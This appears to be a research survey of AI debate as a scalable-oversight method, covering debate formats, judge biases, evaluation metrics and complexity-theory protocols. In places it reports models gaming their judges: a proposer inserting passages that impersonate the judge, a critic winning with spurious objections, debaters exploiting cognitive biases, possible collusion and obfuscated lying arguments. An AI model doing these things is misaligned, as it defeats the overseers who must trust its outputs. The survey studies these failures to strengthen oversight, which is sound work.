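# How debate format and channel constraints affect truth-finding in AI debate

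## AI debate as a method of oversight, and how to tell truth from persuasion

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing verdicts before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's choice of winner becomes feedback for training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tried it with human debaters, with language models instructed to debate and, most recently, with models trained to win. The rules of these debates have varied widely, which matters because a debater wins by convincing the judge, and the more convincing side is not always right.

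The case for having a weaker judge oversee a stronger system comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, which it can do without being truthful. Researchers call the problem of giving good feedback on work that one cannot check unaided "scalable oversight".

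Human raters also run out of time, because a single attempt at a long task can fill millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind research post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect developers to let current models grade the training of the next generation, while people write the grading rules and audit the results. The judge is again weaker than the system it grades. In the paper of the same name, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) study judge hacking, a problem that tends to follow, in which the model in training learns to win by exploiting errors that its judge makes regularly.

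### How a debate runs

The 2018 version is a zero-sum game in which both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge is instructed, for example, to favour whichever agent said the most useful true thing, and names a winner after reading the whole exchange.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, rather than compare every possible destination, because the debaters have found that the choice depends on it. Irving and colleagues supported the idea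 with a result from complexity theory and a toy game about the pixels of an image, and left debate in ordinary language as a proposal for others to test.

Debate was meant as a way to train models. Copies of one model debate each other, the judge's verdicts supply the reward, and the model learns to give answers that survive attack. After training, the agents can state their answers without debating. The DeepMind team likewise keeps only the proposer's first answer at deployment and discards the rest of the exchange, including the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that the critic may lie, so long as the proposer's answers are correct. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the merits of the case.

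A developer could also run debates after deployment to catch a model saying something false. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) treats this use as a separate problem from training. A risk specific to this use is that two systems that already share bad aims could collude to fool the judge instead of exposing each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a verdict is informative only when both sides are trying to win.

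AI researchers also use "debate" to mean "multi-agent debate", in which several models exchange answers to a problem, revise them and often choose a final answer by majority vote. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate with Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as collaborative reasoning at inference time. The models share a goal, and there is no separate judge to persuade. Good results from this method show that models can pool their reasoning, but they are little evidence that a weak judge can tell which of two strong opponents is right.

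### The premise, and what it asks of the judge

Oversight by debate depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an agent facing an able opponent does best by being right and explaining why as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say that this is an empirical question. The claim could hold for some kinds of questions or judges and fail for others.

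The judge must be able to decide the last, smallest point on which the debaters still disagree, even if she doesn't know the answer to the original question and couldn't find it herself. She must also decide that point on its merits, even if she started on the wrong side. This second requirement is more worrying because people show belief bias, a tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. An agent that opens with a popular falsehood may therefore be hard to beat. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that came with the paper, compares the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses and acknowledges that people may believe what they want to believe.

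The judge must also score in an unfamiliar way. In the 2018 game, an agent can win by refuting a single point, however many its opponent has made. Without that rule, a short exchange could not represent all the arguments behind a question. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, Alice should win, but a human judge may well still believe the moving one.

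Every judge makes mistakes, and it matters whether they are random or systematic. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human judge as a source of noisy answers. Asking often enough averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a mistake the judge makes every time in the same circumstances, so a safety argument has to deal with systematic mistakes separately. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, adds that debaters can steer their arguments towards these systematic mistakes, so that an error which would seldom matter in ordinary questions comes up repeatedly in debates.

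*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports 196 trials in which human judges gave written explanations and one of the two debaters used an argument that exploited a cognitive bias. The judges sided with that debater 121 times (62%), and no style of reasoning in their explanations protected them. If the bias had no effect and the sides were otherwise evenly matched, the figure would have been near 50%.

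The premise also depends on the format. If the opponent has no turn left to answer a lie, the lie works as well as one that nobody can refute.

### What debate has to beat

A judge who reads a debate and then gets 75% of questions right may have learned a lot from it, or may have known most of the answers already. Experimenters therefore need a comparison, and the usual one is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single AI (or, in their main experiment, a human expert) argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. The experimenters assign that answer, and it is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's length allowance, so that a round of consultancy held as much text as a round of debate.

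Consultancy was designed as a worst case of RLHF, with one expert whom the judge cannot trust and no opponent to object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

Consultancy is a rather weak baseline when the AI is assigned which answer to defend. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that beating it only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. One alternative is open consultancy, in which the AI defends an answer it chooses itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer this version because it has no critic but doesn't force the AI to defend a falsehood. However, the result then depends on how often today's models are right and honest, which may change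 with later models.

The other standard comparison is direct answering, where the judge gets no help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave some judges only the question and the two candidate answers, which also reveals whether the material was in a model judge's training data. Elasky and colleagues had the judge model solve each task from scratch to measure its difficulty.

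In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after debate or consultancy. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Comparing only the final scores would show a nine-point advantage for debate and miss that the debate group started ten points behind. Guessing could account for part of that group's rise, because judges who were guessing would drift back towards 50% on a second try.

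### What a designer can change

A turn is one contribution by one speaker, and a round is one turn by each debater. Designers choose whether turns are sequential, so that the second debater sees what the first said, or simultaneous, so that neither sees the other's turn before giving their own. They also choose the number of rounds, the length of each turn, and whether the judge may ask questions. Finally, they choose the channel, which is what can pass from debaters to judge. Debaters may communicate in writing or speech, live or after a delay, and with or without quotations and documents.

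Timing can help reveal which debater is dishonest. Michael and colleagues found that the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so they held back each pair of speeches until both were ready. Four experiments, all using written debates, show how much debate formats differ.

| Experiment | Order of turns | Rounds | Limit on each turn | What the judge has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Simultaneous openings, then sequential | Judge decides when to stop | 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation | Arguments, and quotations from a story that only the debaters can read |
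| Khan and colleagues | Simultaneous | Three | 150 words | Arguments, and verified quotations from a hidden story |
| Carro and colleagues | Simultaneous | Three | 100 words | Arguments and general knowledge |
| Kenton and colleagues | Solution, then critique | One critique, with a rebuttal in some runs | 50 to 150 words for critique and rebuttal | The problem, the full solution and the critique |

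In the first three studies, the experimenters also assigned the sides, so one debater always defended a wrong answer. The 2018 proposal instead lets its agents choose what to argue, and they may even agree. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement to study, but it means testing a debater that lies because it was told to. Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer and reward the critic for getting that answer rejected.

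### Four measures that can disagree

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. Win rate is the share of debates that a debater wins, and is used to measure persuasiveness. It doesn't require an answer key, which makes it attractive when the correct answer is unknown. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap answers and averaged the two results.

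Win rate and judge accuracy can move in opposite directions. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to sway a judge. Judge accuracy fell as consultants won more often, but rose as debaters became more persuasive. A higher win rate is a sign of better truth-finding only if arguing for the correct answer helps a debater win, and helps more as debaters become more persuasive.

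Judge accuracy can also be misleading. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. Since current models mostly pick correct answers on easy questions, the judge would score very well on them without providing any oversight. They propose instead to measure the AI's incentive to argue for the truth, using a metric called the agent score difference. It is the log of the probability the judge assigns to the AI's answer when the AI argues for the truth, minus the log of that probability when the AI argues for the falsehood. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust the difference is zero, because the judge believes the AI equally in both cases.

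A similar problem arises in experiments where the judge accepts or rejects a single solution. If 90% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore average the judge's performance on correct solutions with its performance on incorrect ones, and Kenton and colleagues use a correlation between verdicts and truth that is zero for a judge who accepts everything.

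In designs of that kind, the result that ultimately matters is proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's solutions that are correct, whatever the judge decides. It can rise even as the judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and others in which proposer accuracy increased while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. In a hypothetical case where 60% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, the judge is right only 48% of the time, worse than a coin flip, but the proposer still doubles its expected reward by giving a correct solution.

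A judge is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right, so that four in five of the verdicts she gives at 80% are correct. Michael and colleagues encouraged calibration by scoring judges on the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability they gave to the correct answer. A judge who gave it 90% lost 0.15 points and one who gave it 10% lost 3.3, so a judge would lower her expected score by overstating her confidence. A well-calibrated judge can be useful even if her overall accuracy is modest, because a developer can discard the verdicts she is unsure of. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study were right in 61% of all verdicts and in 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, though only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

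### Truth advantage and format bias

A small model helps to keep truth and persuasion apart. Suppose a judge leans towards the correct side because it is correct, and also leans towards whichever side the format happens to favour, perhaps the one that spoke last. Let p be the probability that the correct side wins. The simplest way to combine the two leanings is to add them on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

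$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = t \pm b$$

Here t is the truth advantage and b is the format bias. The sign is plus when the format favours the correct side and minus when it favours the incorrect side. The premise of debate is that t is above zero.

Khan and colleagues use the same curve on another scale. They rate debaters by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model gets one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones, and the gap between them is its truth advantage. The agent score difference also reduces to t when identical debaters speak simultaneously and the format favours neither.

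If the correct side has a truth advantage of 0.85 in log-odds (about 148 Elo points) and there is no format bias, it wins 70% of the time. With an order bias of 1.0, the log-odds rise to 1.85 and judge accuracy to 86% when the order favours the correct side, but fall to −0.15 and 46% when it favours the wrong side. An experimenter who always used the same order relative to the correct side could therefore report that the method is excellent or that it is worse than guessing, depending on which order they chose.

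Balancing the order, so that the correct side has the good slot in half the debates, gives an average of 66%. The slot then favours neither side overall, and two equally skilled debaters win equally often. The average is still below 70% because the curve flattens towards the top, so the good slot adds 16 points while the bad slot takes away 24.

Each training reward comes from one debate in a particular order, not from the average over both orders. When the order favors the wrong side, that side wins 54% of the time, and each win reinforces whatever it said. The bias also weakens the incentive to be right. Without the bias, a debater that switches from the wrong answer to the right one raises its chance of winning by 40 points, from 30% to 70%. The bias reduces that gain to about 33 points in either slot. A bias of 3.0 would reduce it to about 8 points, and most rewards would then depend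 on which slot each debater had.

For a sense of scale, the 62% in the cognitive-bias experiment corresponds to log-odds of about 0.5, if the two sides were otherwise equal.

Khan and colleagues had their model judges read each transcript twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time. A trainer could average the two verdicts into a single reward for each debate. This would balance out the effect of position on the page, but not the advantage of a debater who wrote its turn after reading the opponent's.

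### Prompted debaters and trained ones

t and b are fixed in the model, but they change during training because the debaters learn which is easier to exploit.

Most of the evidence comes from inference-only experiments, in which researchers prompt existing models to debate and do not train them on the verdicts. These experiments are cheap to run and show whether a format helps a judge now. But their results depend on how well a model lies when told to, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge of their own benchmark. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) pointed out that experiments had shown debate could make the supervisor more accurate, while the goal was to make the trained model more accurate.

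In best-of-N selection, the experimenter samples N versions of a speech and keeps the one a judge is most likely to favour. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) use it as a stand-in for training in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, and report that choosing among just ten samples is enough to produce judge hacking in some cases. However, best-of-N can only select speeches the model was already fairly likely to give, while reinforcement learning can train it to give very different ones.

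Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the comparison runs, where the judge received the proposer's solution but no critique, reward kept rising while the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned to insert passages impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

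Proposer accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, a modest gain over 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. Accuracy with a critic then stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the gain itself because a developer with no answer key cannot tell when to stop training. It is still unknown whether the same would happen on tasks with no checkable answer, which are the tasks people want debate for.

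The critic also went from often conceding that a solution was correct early in training to rarely doing so late in training. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer until it was winning on almost every problem. An experimenter who had only prompted the starting model would have seen only the early behavior, in which the critic often conceded.

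## What theory says about the number of turns and how much the judge must read

Theorists assume that training has already produced debaters who play perfectly, and ask how much a weak judge could learn from a given number of turns. They use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems need. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

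A judge program working alone can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can handle the larger class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. This second setup corresponds to oversight without debate, and it fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice.

With a second turn, Bob can point out the flaw. Alice now wins only if she has an answer x to the question q that the judge H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes:

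$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Questions of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes whose first level is NP. If Alice may answer Bob's objection, the formula gains another "there exists" and the judge can decide questions at the third level. In general, a debate of n turns reaches level n. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Perfect play in Go, with a limit on the number of moves, is one such problem.

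Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and they don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. But the analogy suggests that a judge may be unable to answer some questions correctly after a short debate, however able the debaters are.

### One path through a tree of claims

A debate can have more turns without requiring much more checking. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with an example about counting prime numbers. In a small version of it, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them must be wrong. Bob says which one is wrong, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

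| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 primes up to 8, and 3 from 9 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 prime up to 12, and 2 from 13 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 prime up to 14, and 1 from 15 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, and 16 is not |

The judge adds a few small numbers and then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. The full tree of claims has 16 leaves, and the judge checks one. A range of a million numbers would take 20 splits and still end in one check. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

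Two features of the format make this possible. Alice can't change her earlier counts, so she can't move the lie once Bob gets close to it. And the debate never branches, because the debaters drop every claim they agree on. In theory the judge could follow a debate of 100 statements by reading three at a time, although Irving and colleagues suspect that people restricted this way would make more mistakes.

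### The pixel game

The 2018 paper's one experiment tested the value of binding claims. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset, but the judge, a small neural network, did not. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels of the digit until the judge had seen four or six. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest program could choose misleading ones. Both chose their moves by a search that played out 10,000 continuations against the judge, so their play came close to the perfect play the theory assumes.

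| Pixels shown | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar may change its answer | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Committing to an answer made most of the difference. Without commitment, a liar may shift towards whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels resemble, instead of having to defend one digit to the end. Commitment also reduced the honest program's benefit from moving second. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest program won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With commitment, it won 90.4% and 87.4%.

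The headline gain, from 59.4% to 88.9%, somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. With commitment, the judge only had to choose between the two digits the debaters claimed, rather than among all ten as it did with random pixels, so a blind guess would have been right half the time instead of a tenth. In the version without commitment, the judge still chose among ten digits, and letting the opponents choose the pixels raised accuracy by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six.

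The channel mattered too. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest program could not show the judge an empty space where an 8 would have a stroke.

### What happens when the turns run out

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) generalizes the pixel game into a model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals the true value of one feature. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on these values, except that she ignores the debaters' reasons for revealing them. The debater whose answer is closer to her final belief wins, and the debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

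If the answer depends on at most N features, the error is zero, because the honest debater alone can reveal all of them. If it depends on N + 1 features, the worst-case error can be 1, and for some questions the average error is ½.

Suppose a judge must decide whether all ten parts of a machine are sound. They are, but she starts out thinking each part is independently as likely to be faulty as sound. Each round, the honest debater shows that one more part is sound, while its opponent talks about something else. After five rounds, the judge thinks the probability that all ten parts are sound is 1/2⁵, or about 3%, so stopping the debate there would produce a confident wrong verdict. Her probability reaches 50% after nine rounds and 100% after ten.

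Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They describe two more ways a debate can fail. In an unstable debate, each new fact can reverse the verdict, so the judge sides with whoever spoke last. In a stalled debate, the dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that the honest debater can answer only by spending a turn on an equally unlikely fix. Each such problem uses up a round, and adding rounds also gives the dishonest debater more time to stall.

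If the judge's final belief under optimal play differs by δ depending on who speaks first, the worst-case error is at least δ/2. Running the same debate in both orders can therefore reveal a bad format without knowing the correct answer. Matching results don't show that the format is good, since the judge can be wrong in both orders.

Short debates work well when the pieces of evidence are independent. Each piece then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, so both debaters do best by presenting their strongest evidence, and the order makes no difference. If they present the strongest first, the judge can also stop early. For example, a debater who trails by 3 in log-odds, whose last item was worth 0.5 and who has four turns left, can gain at most 2 more and so cannot catch up. The remaining error depends on how much evidence each side has not yet presented. Short debates also work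 well when a few features matter much more than the rest, because the verdict can be nearly right long before the judge has seen everything.

Feature debate is a harsh model because its debaters can only reveal facts, not make claims about them. In the machine example, if a debater who alleged a fault had to name the faulty part, one check would settle the matter instead of ten. Kovařík and Carey themselves expect commitments and high-level claims to be critical to debate's success.

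### Counting the bits the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, across the input and the transcript, that a judge must read to decide correctly whenever the honest side plays perfectly.

Suppose the disputed answer is the output of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. In one format, the debaters walk back from the output towards the input, taking turns to choose which wire to follow, and the judge reads one bit per level of the circuit plus one bit of input. In the other format, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination, Alice first writes down the value of every gate and Bob then names one gate that she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits for a circuit of s gates, and then three more bits for the values of that gate and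 its two inputs. For a million gates arranged in 1,000 levels, the judge reads 1,001 bits in the first format and 23 in the second.

One very long turn followed by a very short one can therefore require less reading than a thousand brief exchanges, if the judge skips almost all of the long turn. Harder problems still need rounds of argument. After those rounds, Alice writes out the judge's evaluation of the debate, Bob points to one alleged mistake in it, and the judge checks that.

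With this addition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads on the order of log n bits, for an input of n bits, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of advice that depends only on the input's length. They also prove that if the answer depends on every input bit, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and that choosing at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

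For an input of a million bits, the judge needs at least around 20 queries. The paper gives that figure for problems of any complexity, but by its own formula a computation with a trillion gates could take 43, which is still very few.

However, the number of bits the judge reads doesn't include the length of the transcript. Alice has to write a trillion gate values so that the judge can read only 43 bits. A bit in a circuit is also much easier to judge in isolation than a sentence in an argument, and the protocol requires Bob to always know where the mistake is.

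### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could do his part in the prime-counting game because he could count the primes himself. A debater with limited computing power may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that this happened when people debated physics problems. The dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

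A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to prove composite but extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater wants to show that it is prime, so it picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. It can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

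Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, since a judge could learn that claims about factoring are suspicious. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest ones. In their recipe for such arguments, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant subclaim and argues that it supports the debater's answer. Each subclaim would probably be true if that answer were right and is about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough repetitions, some of the subclaims are probably false, but the honest debater can't tell which.

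Honest arguments can be just as long. One of their honest arguments already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of individual claims for the honest side to win. Long arguments require this much certainty because small doubts about each claim add up. If an argument needs 100 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of holding.

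Extra rounds gave debate its power in the 2018 analysis, but they work against an honest debater who has to guess where the error is. If a false claim splits in two at each round, the debater's chance of reaching the error halves each time, falling to about one in a million after 20 splits.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that limiting the debaters' computing power shrinks the class of problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems for which a debater can write out a complete proof and a checker with access to random numbers can verify it. They think this rules out a lot of real expertise, because an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their evidence comes from a small group of debaters and one subject. They are less sure that the tactic adds much in free-form debates,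 where a liar can already be ambiguous or change the topic.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses the problem of hidden detail by having one debater, Alice, write out her entire reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The other debater, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and a human judges only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. Bob can find the error by going through the transcript and predicting what a human would say about each step. For reasoning of T steps, the honest debater needs little more than T steps of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

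The difficulty is that T can be very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may solve a problem with learned shortcuts that no human could judge directly. If the solution takes 1,000 such steps, and justifying each one to a human takes 1,000 more, the full transcript has a million steps. A two-level debate would need only 2,000, because Alice would expand just the one step that Bob challenged. But Bob may then know that one of the first 1,000 steps is wrong without knowing which, which is the obfuscated arguments problem again.

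### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the levels but changes Bob's job. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. Alice's reward in each round is proportional to the size of Bob's error, and she gains only if she named its direction correctly.

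Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice gains almost nothing from an error she can't find herself, because whichever subclaim she picks is probably true and Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by 0.01.

But Bob can spread the same mild doubt over an honest argument. Alice therefore needs an argument that survives it, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. An argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims has ρ = 100, because each subclaim could be wrong 1% of the time, with exactly one wrong every time. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition of stability that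 had affected the main theorem.

An honest Alice with a stable argument can then expect a positive reward against any Bob. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average reward close to zero or below. If a correct answer has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which is safer than accepting a wrong answer.

The formulas also show how demanding this would be in practice. With ρ = 4 and a tree three levels deep, the theorem guarantees honest Alice an expected reward of only 1/256, although the reward for a single round can be as high as 1. Each further level divides the guaranteed reward by four, and noise in the judge's decisions could easily obscure a reward this small. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

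### Sampling the subclaims that matter

The three researchers who found the error in the definition also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, noticed that stability is the same thing as a known quantity called fractional block sensitivity. It measures how well a decisive lie can hide. Call a set B of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in B would reverse the conclusion. Give each sensitive block a weight w of zero or more, such that the blocks containing any one subclaim i have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

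$$\rho=\max\sum_{B} w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{B\ni i} w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

In the paper's example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do, the claim is false only if at least a quarter of the papers she counted don't support it, so ρ is 4. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, one miscounted paper is enough to overturn the majority, so ρ is 50. If the claim requires all 99 papers to support it, ρ is 99.

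At each level, Alice lists her subclaims and her answers to them. Bob computes ρ, and Alice loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob draws a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim. With these weights, a lie at one level leads to a lie at the next with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, a human judges one leaf, and a dishonest Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

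For ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. About 190 runs, with one human judgement each, would catch a lie with 95% probability. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 judgements.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. If every step in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf asks a different question, a checker with an error probability of at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries. In the same example, a checker with a 5% error rate needs at least 58 queries. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge, so rearranging the turns cannot lower it.

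Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol on every question, meaning that it is each debater's best policy whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee that holds only on average over questions. It is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob's winning reply may depend on hers. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training much more stable, which is plausible because each debater faces an opponent that keeps changing as it learns.

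However, the guarantee depends on repeating the debate. In a single run of the example, an honest Alice always wins, but a lying Alice may win 63 times out of 64. Telling the truth then raises her chance of winning by less than two percentage points, so a trainer who rewarded her for winning single debates would barely discourage lying.

Bob now only needs to understand how the argument fits together, not to be good at finding flaws, so it is unclear what a second debater adds. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) leave out the second debater in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of them truthful. In their main protocols, a single AI proves its result to a judge who spot-checks the human answers it relies on. This works if changing a small fraction of those answers would not change the result, and the number of checks needed is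 roughly inversely proportional to that fraction. However, their method needs a precise description of the whole computation at the start, while a debater can develop its argument during the debate.

### How far the assumptions hold

Perfect play is the least realistic assumption in the 2018 analysis. Irving and colleagues say they don't know how debaters behave when they are only close to optimal. They describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that when one lies again, it wins. The pixel game supports the theory, but it lasted at most six moves and let the debaters test every move on the judge beforehand. The physics debates count against the theory, since capable people who knew that an argument was wrong couldn't find the error. The newer protocols require less of Bob and more of Alice, who must find a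 stable argument and be able to answer every subclaim in it.

Systematic errors by the judge are harder to deal with, because most of these models define the truth at a leaf as whatever the human says. Doubly-efficient debate handles random noise by having Alice predict how often people would say yes and then asking them repeatedly, but a mistake that people always make still counts as correct. In the prime-counting game, a judge who always takes 15 for a prime lets a lying Alice win. Even in a range of a million numbers, one such error is enough for a liar who knows about it to win.

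Stable arguments give some protection against the judge's mistakes. If Alice expects the judge to misread a few papers, she can concede those and keep her majority. This fails when the judge misreads every paper of a certain kind. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this doesn't correct errors that the answers share.

The last assumption is that claims break down into parts that a judge can assess. Irving and colleagues expect this to work when considerations simply add up, as in Kovařík and Carey's model of independent evidence, but are unsure about other cases. Some arguments also rest on concepts that the judge doesn't have.

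Even a task that divides neatly can be unsuitable. The doubly-efficient paper and Chen and colleagues both use an AI that drafts legal contracts as a motivating example, because every passage has to be right and a misplaced comma has cost companies millions. A contract of 500 clauses that is acceptable only if every clause is sound has a sensitivity of 500, so random sampling saves the judge no work compared with reading the whole document. The judge can avoid that work only if an opponent can find the bad clause.

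## What the judge can check: quotes, hidden documents and shared evidence

Finding the bad clause in a contract settles the debate only because the judge can read the clause herself. If she has never seen the document, she has to rely on what the debaters say is in it. Khan and colleagues point out that the dishonest debater could then invent an alternative story in which its answer is correct. A designer therefore has to decide what the debaters can prove to the judge before deciding how long they speak or in what order.

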